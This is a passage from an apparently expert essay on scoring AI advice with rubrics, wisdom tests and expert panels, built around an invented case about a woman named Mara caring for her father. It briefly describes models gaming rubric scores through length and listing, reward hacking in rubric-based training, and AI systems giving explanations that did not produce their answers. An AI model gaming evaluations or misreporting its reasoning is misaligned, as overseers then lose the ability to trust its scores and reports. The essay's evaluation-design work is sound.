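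An additive rubric therefore measures coverage well, but it gives little or no credit for putting the right consideration first, giving it the right amount of attention, or reaching a decision, which are large parts of practical wisdom.

### Coverage and length in real rubrics

Five criteria for an invented case prove little about professional benchmarks, but longer rubrics have similar weaknesses. One PRBench task asks how to keep a liquidity ratio above the regulatory minimum during a market shock. Its rubric gives ten points for at least three numerical warning triggers and ten for naming all four steps in a given list. It also gives seven points for putting some of the borrowing in the right order, so its writers saw the need to test priority but gave it less weight than either list.

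*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what additive scoring rewards by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the scores changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the critical recommendation lowered the score by 0.9, no more than the change from a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test also made almost no difference. An answer could therefore lose its most important advice, gain one loosely relevant term and still score higher.

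If a rubric gives points for mentioning things, longer replies should tend to score higher. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested this by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. The median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 800 to 2,500 for the other, and both models' scores rose with it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found, across 4,000 replies, that longer ones met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with meeting criteria that require something to be absent.

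In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six automated judges tended to score longer answers to the same question higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But two families of models had nearly the same average scores, 0.875 and 0.868, even though one wrote answers of about 230 characters and the other about 520. Extra words apparently raised an answer's score only when they covered more of the criteria. The same seems to hold for PRBench, where three models wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring ones but did not beat them. D's advantage over A and B comes from its completeness, so a terse list covering the same points would have it too.

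### Making the list lose

An evaluator who sees D win can change the rubric in several ways. The next table shows six changes, applied one at a time to Mara's case.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 0.81 | 0.77 | −0.04 | 1.00 |
| Extra 10 points for recommending one course of action | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Zero for recommending nothing or for urging her to quit at once | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
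| Savings points only for checking the cost of the course recommended | 0.81 | 0.77 | −0.04 | 0.77 |
| Criteria in two groups, each all or nothing | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| No credit below three of the four positive criteria | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 off for every 100 characters above 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.77 | −0.04 | 0.80 |

The simplest change is to add a criterion for taking a position. It needs a weight above 6 to put D below both A and B, and most evaluators would probably give it more than that. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the physicians who write their rubrics use similar criteria, such as whether the reply answers the user's core question near the start and whether it avoids replacing substance with "please consult a physician".

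The drawback is that C also takes a position, so its score rises to 0.25. The evaluator can prevent this by giving the points only for a course that keeps Mara's job open, or only for one on a list of defensible courses. D could still add "on balance, try six months of leave" to the end of its list and score 36 out of 36. That might make it a better reply, but the recommendation may not be based on the list. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warns against rubrics that check only "whether A is mentioned" and recommends checking whether the intermediate steps support the final result, which begins to score the reasoning behind the advice.

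### Criteria that fail the whole reply

In an additive rubric, a reply can offset penalties by earning points on other criteria. Suppose C still urges Mara to quit at once, but also works out her savings, discusses the sibling and mentions unpaid leave before dismissing it. It would now earn 26 points, lose 9 and score 0.65, although the advice is as bad as before. A gate, meaning a criterion that sets the whole score to zero, prevents this.

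Zhao and colleagues use a gate in their benchmark, so any safety-critical error removes all the points for that case. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a set of professional tasks for AI agents, has a similar rule for instructions to a cutting machine. If the tool would collide with the part, the instructions score zero, no matter how closely the finished shape matches the design.

*PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on editing slides, rejected a strict gate because it often gave no credit for partial progress. It instead gives proportional credit for critical criteria and limits the penalty for failing the other criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the gate but allows a reply to only partly meet one essential criterion. The score drops to zero if the reply fails one or only partly meets two.

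In Mara's case, a gate against recommending nothing should not apply to replies that ask for the facts needed to choose a course. An evaluator who changes the case needs to recheck the gates as well as the acceptable set. A mistaken gate does much more damage than a mistaken weight, so it makes sense to reserve gates for errors that no competent adviser would defend.

### Conditional criteria and groups

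A single list of criteria suits some acceptable answers better than others. Answer B needs a plan for the end of the six months, while A needs someone to look after the father on the days when Mara works. If the rubric requires both, each answer loses points for omitting something that only the other needs. Conditional criteria avoid this. A reply that recommends moving in must say what would end the trial, and a reply that recommends paid care must say who covers which days. Zheng and colleagues similarly ask physicians whether a reply that recommends self-management also says when that would no longer be safe.

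The evaluator must decide how to score a criterion when its condition doesn't apply, as with D, which recommends neither course. If the grader treats the criterion as met, or removes it from the total, D keeps its perfect score. If only replies that recommend something can earn the points, D falls to 0.77, level with B. Combining that rule with the extra 10 points for taking a position brings D down to 0.56, with A at 0.86 and B at 0.83. Together, these changes seem the most useful for advice, because they lower D's score for not taking a position while allowing A and B to be good in different ways.

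*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria instead. A reply earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every positive criterion in the group and triggers none of the negative ones, so it can no longer make up for a missed decision with easy points from the same group. But when Mara's criteria are split into one group about family and another about money, reversibility and quitting, D's lead grows. A and B each miss one criterion and so lose a whole group's weight, while D loses nothing because no criterion covers its fault.

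The researchers therefore add a failure clause to each group, naming a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. With groups and failure clauses, deleting the critical recommendation lowered the score by 2.2 points instead of 0.9, and adding the needless test lowered it by 5.8. Grouping the original criteria without the clauses made little difference to the drop from the deletion. A clause that voids any group whose considerations lead to no recommendation would give D a score of zero.

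### A threshold in place of an average

Zheng and colleagues wanted to stop replies from building up a respectable average out of scattered points. Their benchmark has 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria of equal weight, and a reply gets no credit unless it meets at least ten. Above that, credit rises steadily. If a reply meets *h* criteria, it earns

max(0, *h* − 9)/21,

so nine criteria earn nothing, ten earn 5%, 20 earn 52% and all 30 earn 100%.

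They set the threshold by asking physicians to answer 285 of the cases and having other physicians mark the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria. The median was nine, so at least half of the physicians' own answers would have earned no credit. This seems more likely to be because physicians leave out many points they consider obvious or unimportant in the case than because many of the answers were poor. If so, the threshold partly measures how explicit a reply is.

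The 11 models Zheng and colleagues tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under the threshold rule. Most of this gap follows from the formula, although the researchers take it as a sign that many replies earn isolated points. A model that met 52.1% of the criteria in every case, and so never missed the threshold, would score 31.6%, close to the 32.9% scored by GPT-5.2, the best model tested. The absolute scores are also low by design, because the researchers removed cases on which an earlier group of models had done well.

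Other results from the same study are more informative. Across all the models, 2,608 replies narrowly missed the threshold, meeting eight or nine criteria, and four-fifths of what they lacked was specific to the case. Models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as those on disclaimers and communication, but only 38.8% of those on the clinical content of the case. In one case, about suspected lung inflammation in a patient receiving immunotherapy, every model left out the same specialist tests. Evaluators of other kinds of advice could easily report results for generic and case-specific criteria separately, and they would often learn more from this than from a threshold.

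Reporting recommendations separately would also help. In Zhao and colleagues' 365 cases based on real laboratory reports, ten models averaged 0.770 for identifying the relevant clinical information but 0.160 for making recommendations. The two stages' criteria may differ in strictness, but a single total would hide this pattern, which is much like answer D's.

### HealthBench Professional and the charge for length

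In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own questions about consultations, documentation and research. It uses conversations written by physicians and several levels of physician scoring, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, report that OpenAI chose the benchmark's 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, and they list specialist adjudication among its emphases. The benchmark uses the same basic formula as HealthBench but has much shorter rubrics. Farrow and colleagues counted an average of 2.16 criteria per case, compared with 11.45 in their HealthBench sample.

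Fewer criteria leave less to gain from listing everything. They also make each judgment count for more, and allow more errors to go unmarked.

The other main change is a penalty for length, which begins at 2,000 characters. Developers can design for it, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco of the company TietAI did by giving their system a final writing stage that aims for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and never exceeds 4,000. The system scored 62.7 in May 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that, at the benchmark's launch, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, the GPT-5.4 model it runs on 48.1, and physicians' written answers 43.7. OpenAI made both the benchmark and the product that scored highest at launch, and all these models have since been superseded. As with the physicians in the Chinese study, a lower score means that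 the answers met fewer criteria, but the advice may or may not have been worse.

These scores also depend on how much of the conversation evaluators send to the system. In 22% of the cases, the user asks a follow-up question, but a commonly used test program sends the system only the last message. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco sent the whole conversation, their system's score rose from 61.0 to 66.0, as measured by one automated grader, because the rubrics are written for a system that has seen the earlier messages.

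A length penalty discourages padding, but it doesn't identify which words are padding. If D runs to 4,000 characters, the invented penalty in the table lowers its score to 0.80, still above B. If D's author then cuts the list to 2,000 characters, it gets the perfect score back. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found something similar in models whose answers had become long and less appropriate after training on rubric scores. Making the answers 42% shorter left their appropriateness unchanged. The penalty can also lower the score of good advice, because a plan for Mara that covers a third fall, a refused leave request and the end of the trial needs some room. A reasonable compromise is to base the limit on the length of good human answers to the same case, and to use it alongside a criterion for taking a position.

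### Errors that nobody listed

Rubrics can also miss plain mistakes. Farrow and colleagues took model answers to health questions, inserted a single error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning, and scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. The most common result was a tie. They reported the chance that the original scores higher, counting ties as half, so 0.5 would mean that the rubric scores didn't distinguish the two versions. The figure was 0.599 for HealthBench and close to 0.5 for HealthBench Professional. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the altered answers judged that 80.3% of the errors would change the diagnosis or treatment.

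Rubrics worked best when a criterion stated the fact that the error altered. In a separate test on pairs of correct and false answers, removing the criteria that checked specific facts raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error also helped, although evaluators can only do this for errors that someone has thought of. A criterion for fabricated evidence caught 90.6% of the fabrications but often flagged genuine studies too.

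The same is true of Mara's rubric. A reply could recommend B and meet every criterion while assuring her that her employer is legally obliged to hold her job for six months, when it may have no such obligation. She might then take a risk without knowing it. One remedy is to ask graders to report any serious error they notice, even if no criterion covers it, and then check those reports against evidence.

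### Whether good judgment can be codified

Some philosophers would expect rubrics to have these problems. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell develops Aristotle's view that no set of rules settles every practical question. He argues that if a wise person tries to write down everything they know about how to live, applying even a careful code mechanically will sometimes give an answer that the same person recognises as wrong. In his view, what they know is closer to a trained ability to see which feature of a situation calls for action, including in cases their rules didn't anticipate.

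McDowell argues that consistency in practical judgment is no evidence of a hidden rule, because even in arithmetic a rule alone doesn't explain why people agree. He uses Wittgenstein's example of someone continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Any finite set of examples or instructions fits more than one way of continuing, though we feel that the rule "add 2" guarantees the next step. People continue the series alike because they share a training and a sense of what counts as doing the same thing.

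He also rejects the idea that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against each other. When a situation demands something, competing considerations may cease to count as reasons. If Mara's father were dying, a wise adviser might give her salary no weight, rather than 6 points against his 8. Gates capture a little of this, since no number of other points can offset them, but someone still has to recognize when a gate applies.

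The best defence of rubrics is that their criteria need not be general rules. McDowell argues against a code that people could apply to new cases without further judgment. An evaluator who writes a rubric for Mara has already studied her case and decided that her savings matter here. The rubric records that judgment, which does not extend to anyone else's savings.

Some evidence suggests that writing criteria for each case helps. In Farrow and colleagues' tests, question-specific criteria distinguished the original answers from the altered ones somewhat better than generic criteria did (0.61 against 0.54). But real rubrics are only partly specific. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, about 42% of the criteria appear in only one case, and many of the others recur widely.

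This defence answers McDowell's objection about the case but not about the replies, because the evaluator writes the rubric before knowing what systems will suggest. Suppose a fifth reply tells Mara to have a doctor review her father's medicines before anyone changes jobs, since some medicines cause falls. That could be the wisest advice, but it would earn 8 points for the father's needs and perhaps 7 for a reversible step, so it could score at most 0.58, far below D's score. An evaluator who recognises its value can add a criterion and mark all the replies again, but the judgment that prompted the change did not come from the rubric.

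## Scoring the reasoning behind the advice

Scoring how a reply reaches its recommendation gives unexpected advice, such as the review of the father's medicines, a better chance of a fair mark. The evaluator checks whether the reply identifies what matters in Mara's situation, weighs it sensibly and allows for what nobody knows. A reply that recommends keeping her job and one that recommends moving in can then both score well.

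Psychologists have marked people's reasoning like this for decades, so there is some evidence about how well it works.

### The Berlin Wisdom Paradigm

The five criteria of wisdom that Baltes and Staudinger use belong to a test known as the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm. It works as follows.

1. A participant practises thinking aloud, then hears a short problem about an invented person. In one problem, a friend phones to say they have decided to end their life. In another, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away.
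2. The participant says aloud what the person might consider and do. Some versions allow ten minutes to think first, as *Wisdom and value orientations* describes.
3. The researchers record and transcribe the response.
4. Raters who have trained with a manual mark the transcript on each criterion, from 1 (very little correspondence to an ideal response) to 7 (very strong correspondence).

Baltes and Staudinger generally call a response wise only if it scores high on all five criteria, for instance above 5 on each. Few people manage this. *Wisdom-related knowledge*, a study of 60 adults, classified 5% of responses as wise. In *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom*, the average score was 3.19 and the highest was 5.10.

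Individual raters agree only moderately. In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) trained ten students and assigned two to each criterion. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.47 for lifespan contextualism (attention to the many contexts and stages of a life) to 0.72 for procedural knowledge. The total of all ten ratings was more reliable, with an internal consistency of 0.85, where 1 would mean the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. In earlier studies the team had tried to save money by using fewer raters or written responses, but neither worked well. Chatbots also respond in writing, so the method may work poorly for them too.

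If the scores measure wisdom, people considered wise should score well. In one study that Baltes and Staudinger describe, a panel of non-psychologists narrowed 156 candidates to 21 public figures, none of them a psychologist. These people did at least as well as clinical psychologists, so the test doesn't simply reward talking like a psychologist. Glück and colleagues used newspapers and radio in the Austrian province of Carinthia to ask for nominations of wise people. The nominees averaged 3.17, compared with 2.62 for people of similar age and gender. But the nominees also had more education and larger vocabularies, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for this (p = 0.057). Some of the score may therefore reflect verbal skill, which is a strength of language models.

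The link between scores and behaviour is weaker still. Baltes and Staudinger acknowledged in 2000 that they had no evidence that high scorers manage their own lives better or that others seek their advice. Glück and colleagues repeat the objection that an intelligent person may respond wisely to an invented problem but act much less wisely when they face a similar one in their own life.

### Answers A and D under two Berlin criteria

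The criterion of recognising and managing uncertainty has two parts, and the replies to Mara differ on them. Under Answer A, she keeps her job and takes part-time leave, which she could extend or end as her father's condition changes. Even if the answer says little about uncertainty, its plan can be adapted to several futures, so it deserves a fairly good mark. It would deserve a better one if it included what to do after a third fall. Answer D recognises more unknowns than A does, from the cause of the falls to her chances of finding another job, but it doesn't help her manage them, because it doesn't say which to settle first or what to do in the meantime.

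To score lifespan contextualism, a rater looks for the different areas of a life, the connections between them, and a sense of past, present and future. Answer A covers Mara's work and her father's care but leaves out the sibling. Answer D covers the sibling too, and would probably score higher. How much higher depends on whether the rater requires connections, which a list can easily omit, such as that help from the sibling would reduce the paid care Mara has to buy.

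The Berlin criteria therefore don't guarantee that D loses. Baltes and Staudinger give as their high-scoring example a response about the 15-year-old that considers whether she is terminally ill, has just lost her parents or lives in another culture. In the abbreviated version they print, the speaker never says whether she should marry. Their low-scoring speaker says firmly that she should not, which may well be right, but loses marks for considering no exceptions. A rater who learned from this pair could easily overrate D, so an evaluator of advice would need to add a criterion for reaching a decision. Raters might also disagree about D, because the two criteria applied here had the lowest correlations between raters in Glück and colleagues' study.

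### Wise-reasoning tasks

The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues study a narrower ability, reasoning well about conflicts between people. Participants read about a social dilemma and say how it might unfold or what should happen next. Raters score the responses for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, integration of perspectives, and flexibility, which means recognizing that situations are uncertain and change.

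In a questionnaire version, the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, people recall a recent conflict and rate 21 statements about how they handled it, such as "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect". *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* reports an internal consistency of 0.90 for this scale, though the figure would also be high if people consistently overrated themselves.

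Brienza and Grossmann (2017), in *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, compared self-reports with observed reasoning in an online survey of 2,145 people and a laboratory study of 299. On both measures, people of higher social class reasoned less wisely about conflicts. The pattern remained after they allowed for cognitive ability, so the measures seem to capture something other than intelligence. *Aging and wisdom* describes some studies in which older people reasoned better about social dilemmas and others in which age made no difference. It also reports that people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own.

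In one variant, which is very close to what a chatbot does, participants give advice on four life dilemmas, and two trained raters score the advice from 0 to 4 for humility, flexibility and perspective-taking. In *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising*, the reliability of these ratings ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising* cites an earlier finding that such scores predicted clinical psychologists' assessments of the potential for preventing suicide. That finding bears more directly on the quality of advice than the other human evidence does, although it compares the scores with other judgments rather than with what happened to anyone.

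Johnson and colleagues propose adapting wise-reasoning tasks for AI. They would write new, detailed dilemmas, because models may have seen the published ones in training. Human raters would score the responses, or other models could if their scores match those of people.

### MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning of language models on 1,000 moral dilemmas. In 59% of them, the model advises a person, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In the others, the model has to decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 scoring criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and weighted each from −3 to 3.

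The main results are for thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model generates before its final answer. An automated judge scored the traces of 14 models.

| Dimension | What the criteria cover | Share of criteria | Average satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Relevant considerations and assumptions | 39% | 53% |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13% | 54% |
| Logical process | How considerations interact and trade off | 24% | 48% |
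| Helpful outcome | Available actions and their implications | 16% | 50% |
| Harmless outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 8% | 81% |

The averages come from the paper's table of results, and its discussion gives figures a few points lower. Models scored highest on avoiding harm, which they can partly achieve by leaving things out of the trace, and lowest on explaining how to weigh one consideration against another.

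The researchers also tested whether opposite recommendations could score equally well. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion, and a second group wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusion. Scores differed significantly between the three quality levels. The two sets of high-quality reasoning averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a small bias towards one side, but a large one is unlikely. This is good evidence that process criteria can reward reasoning without requiring a particular conclusion.

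*MoReBench* scores had almost no correlation (−0.245 to 0.216) with four general measures: Chatbot Arena (users' preferences), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), AIME 25 (mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming). With so few models, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected, and much stronger models have since appeared. Still, the result shows that an evaluator shouldn't assume a model with high scores in mathematics reasons well about dilemmas.

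In every family of models, a small or medium-sized model had the highest score before any correction for length, which the researchers suggest is because smaller models spell out more steps. After they corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. The criteria still form a weighted rubric, so a long list like answer D could collect many points.

### A questionnaire with scores near the top

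*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) introduces VirtueMap, a questionnaire of seven dilemmas with five prepared responses each. The model ranks the responses from most to least ethically preferable and must not explain its ranking. In one dilemma, a colleague has made a spreadsheet error in a report that management has already praised, and the responses range from reporting the error at once to leaving it unchanged.

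The scoring key orders the same responses by how strongly each expresses a virtue. The ranks carry 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. For each response, the researchers multiply its points in the model's ranking by its points in the key, then add the five products to get *A*. The score is

100 × (*A* − 35)/20,

which gives 100 for a perfect match and 0 for the exact reverse. Across nine families of models, the average was 90.4 for practical wisdom and between 76.9 and 82.3 for justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance.

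High scores are easier to get than they look. A random ranking averages 50, but if the key puts leaving the report unchanged last, a model that also ranks it last and orders the other four responses at random averages 75 on that dilemma. The models' averages for practical wisdom all fell between 87.4 and 93.4, so the questionnaire barely separates them. More than 100 people checked each proposed ordering for the key, and the researchers kept it only if at least 95% agreed, but they showed people the proposed order first. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos acknowledge that this makes agreement more likely, and they say the results don't show that models have virtues.

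Ranking prepared responses has a similar weakness to self-report, even though the models don't describe themselves, because the respondent only has to recognise what looks good. Glück and colleagues gave the same people three self-report scales and a Berlin problem. The self-report scores fell mostly in the upper half of their scales and the Berlin scores mostly in the lower half, and the two correlated at only 0.23 to 0.30. People, at least, find it much easier to endorse wise-sounding statements than to produce a wise response. A model that ranks answer B above answer C can tell them apart, but it might still write C when Mara asks.

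### Separating the option from the reason

Two replies can recommend the same thing for different reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this by pairing each option a reply could recommend with each value it could appeal to. In Mara's case, the four combinations might look like this.

| | Appeals to caring for family | Appeals to her career |
|---|---|---|
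| Keep the job and arrange care | Her salary pays for more care than she could give alone | She may never get an equivalent job again |
| Move in for six months | Her father needs help and company now | Planned leave is safer than resigning in a crisis later |

The researchers used two language models to screen 200 everyday dilemmas from *MoReBench* for those whose options served clearly opposed values, and kept 18. GPT-5.5 wrote the four replies to each, and 121 people in the US and UK saw eight of the dilemmas. A questionnaire had already measured each person's values, so the researchers could infer which option best matched them. For every dilemma, participants saw replies from three AI advisers and chose the adviser they would want to ask.

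In 40% of choices, participants picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the option they didn't favour. In 31%, they picked the one that matched both their values and their favoured option, and in 29%, the one that matched only the option. The first adviser's lead was statistically significant. When participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing how they would respond, preference shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their values to the one that matched both, and no adviser was clearly ahead.

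Participants were less willing to use any adviser when it would have more control. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about whom to let draft a message and 38% about whom to let act for them. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both involved the same six tasks.

All these choices were hypothetical, so the study measures which advisers people say they would use, not how much they rely on the advice. The questionnaire may also have wrongly identified which option some participants favoured. Still, the results suggest that people care about the reasons for a recommendation as well as the recommendation. These preferences don't show that the reasons are good, because someone may prefer an adviser that appeals to family even when its plan is unsafe.

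### Performed humility

Language models can easily add humble phrases without changing their advice. Glück and colleagues illustrate the Berlin criterion for uncertainty with an idealised speaker who says that "it is very hard to give good advice". A developer could add that sentence to every reply. Suppose answer C began, "I can't know your father as you do, and every family is different", and then told Mara to resign tomorrow. A rater who looked for humble phrases would reward it, even though the opening makes resigning no easier to reverse. Answer B might contain no such phrase, but its six-month trial limits the harm if the advice is wrong.

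An evaluator can test for this by removing the humble sentences and asking raters to score both versions without telling them which is which. If the score falls although the plan is the same, the raters are rewarding the wording. A stricter criterion would give credit for an admitted unknown only when it affects what Mara should do. "The cause of the falls is unclear" would earn nothing alone, but would earn credit if the reply then recommended a medical assessment before any move. The evaluator could also supply the missing fact and see whether the recommendation changes, as with the paired variants of Mara's savings.

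*MoReBench* reports a related pattern, which shows how a balanced tone can accompany advice that is hard to use. Claude Opus 4.1's traces met 53% of the criteria for identifying considerations but only 32% of those for a helpful outcome. The paper also found that Claude traces often analysed a dilemma in a detached way and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. This doesn't prove that the humility was empty, since the final answers may have been more definite. Anthropic has also replaced the model.

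### Whether the stated reasons produced the advice

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Johnson and colleagues warn that AI systems can invent false explanations for their outputs, and note that people may do something similar when they explain their own thinking. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, GPT-5.5 defended either option by appealing to either value when researchers instructed it to, which shows how little a plausible reason proves.

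Thinking traces don't fully solve the problem. Developers of many closed models release only summaries of the traces, and a good trace is weak evidence of a good reply. In *MoReBench*, the correlation between models' trace scores and final-answer scores was 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and neither was statistically significant.

Whether a reply's stated reasons caused its recommendation matters more for some evaluations than for others. If a reply tells Mara that £18,000 will cover six months of leave, she can check the calculation, and it is equally useful whether or not it influenced the recommendation. But an evaluator who wants to predict what the system will tell other people needs to know the real cause. If answer A comes from a general preference for careers, the system could still cite the father's safety as its reason each time, and raters might give all of those replies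 high marks for reasoning.

### Good advice in few words

Suppose a sixth reply to Mara reads, "Don't resign. Ask for six months' unpaid leave, and if your employer refuses, look into paid care." This is sound advice that many people would welcome, but a Berlin rater would have to mark it low because it shows little knowledge of life and mentions few contexts. A low mark is fairer to people in the Berlin test, who know they are supposed to think aloud, than to an adviser who has judged that Mara needs a clear answer. Baltes and Staudinger themselves suggest that wisdom works as a "fast and frugal" rule that reduces a complicated situation to its essentials.

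Correcting for length can overcompensate. In its stricter version, *MoReBench* multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average number of characters. A model that scored 30 with 500 characters would get 60, while one that scored 90 with 2,000 characters would get 45.

A better solution is to ask for the reasoning in a second message. The evaluator can then check the first reply against the acceptable set and separately mark the explanation for how well it handles uncertainty and competing interests. The system may construct the explanation afterwards, so it is poor evidence of how the system reached its advice. But it shows whether the system can defend the advice when Mara asks why. Every system should get the same follow-up question, even if its first reply was long.

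## Using an expert panel and interpreting its disagreement

So far a single evaluator has decided which replies to Mara are acceptable, and the rubric's weights and the marks for reasoning depend on that decision. An expert panel replaces that opinion with several. If nine out of ten members accept answer B, the evaluator has good reason to count it as acceptable. If the panel is split, the evaluator has to find out whether the cause is a mistake, a missing fact or a difference in values.

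### Choosing the panel

No profession is expert in whether Mara, who is 41, should move in with her father. A geriatrician knows about falls, an employment adviser about leave, and a financial adviser about savings. Medical educators face a milder version of this problem when they choose physicians to set the marks for an exam. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommends physicians with good overall experience of a field over experts in narrow parts of it. This suggests that Mara's panel should be made up of people who regularly advise families on the whole situation, such as social workers and general practitioners, with specialists available to check facts.

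Fournier and colleagues also say that a high-stakes exam needs about 15 panel members, that panels of fewer than ten bring more error, and that going beyond 20 adds little. These figures are for total scores on tests with dozens of questions, and a verdict on one case is much less certain. If five of ten experts prefer answer A, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such experts who prefer it runs from about 19% to 81%. Small panels also miss minority views. If one competent adviser in ten holds a certain view, a panel of three has a 73% chance of including nobody who holds it, and a panel of 15 has a 21% chance.

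Many evaluations of AI systems use only two to four experts per answer. This is reasonable for comparing systems across hundreds of cases, because adding cases reduces the error more than adding experts per case. It is a poor way to establish the set of acceptable answers for any one case.

People who have lived through a similar decision probably belong on the panel too. A daughter who has cared for a parent knows how broken nights affect a working week, which a financial adviser may never have considered. Situational judgment tests, which ask candidates how appropriate various responses to a situation would be, offer some precedent. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* combined the answers of 102 experts with those of 20 medical students to set the key for one such test. But a carer whose move ended badly may judge answer B by that result, an example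 of the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. The evaluator can include carers and older people who have had falls, and report their votes separately to show any difference from the professionals.

### Collecting the votes

Experts should not know which system wrote a reply. In *Expert evaluation of GPT-4o and Gemini responses to patient questions*, four surgeons rated two models' answers about an operation on the neck arteries. The researchers put each model's answers in an anonymous booklet and waited at least seven days before handing over the second, so that the surgeons would remember less of the first. This hid the models' names, but a surgeon who disliked the first few answers in a booklet could easily have carried that impression through the rest. Mixing the two models' answers, in a different order for each expert, avoids this.

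Experts should also vote before they talk. Otherwise a confident geriatrician may sway a social worker who hasn't yet formed an opinion. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. Two general practitioners trained on sample cases and then scored each response separately. If their scores differed by more than ten points on any item, a more senior colleague arbitrated or the panel met to reach a consensus. This saves time, but the final score doesn't show that the experts disagreed, so the evaluator should keep the original scores.

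A Delphi study lets experts exchange arguments without meeting. Each member rates the replies privately and gives reasons. An organiser sends everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons, without names, and the members rate again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the ratings stop changing. If one member points out that Mara's employer may refuse unpaid leave, the others can consider this without knowing whether the point came from a professor or a carer.

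Ratings usually converge over the rounds, but some members may change theirs only because they see they are in the minority. To check, the organiser can ask anyone who changes a rating which reason persuaded them. This risk matters less when a panel is writing criteria, because the goal is then a shared rubric. The general practice benchmark used a Delphi process to agree on its rubric.

The definition of consensus also matters. In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, 24 pathology experts reached "concordance" on 141 of 180 questions, meaning that the middle half of their ratings on each question lay within one point of each other. A question could meet that definition even if five of the 24 experts held the opposite view.

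### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of replies on which two experts give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can be high by chance. If both experts accept nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if neither reads the replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*).

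A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two experts judge 100 replies from a good system, then 100 replies of which only about half are acceptable.

| | Mostly good replies | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 85 | 45 |
| Both reject | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first expert accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second expert accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
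| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each expert accepts 90 replies. Two people who each accepted 90% at random would agree on 82% of replies, both accepting 81% and both rejecting 1%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The experts may be just as careful in both sets, but the first contains too few bad replies to provide much evidence that they can recognise one. An evaluator should therefore report both figures and include enough bad replies to make the test informative. For ratings on an ordered scale, weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

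For numerical scores, evaluators often use an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. Suppose differences between replies contribute a variance of 6, differences in the experts' strictness contribute 2, and everything else contributes 4. The intraclass correlation for one expert is 6/(6 + 2 + 4) = 0.5. If *k* experts score every reply and the evaluator averages their scores, the combined variance from the last two sources falls from 6 to 6/*k*. The correlation rises to 0.75 with three experts and 0.91 with ten.

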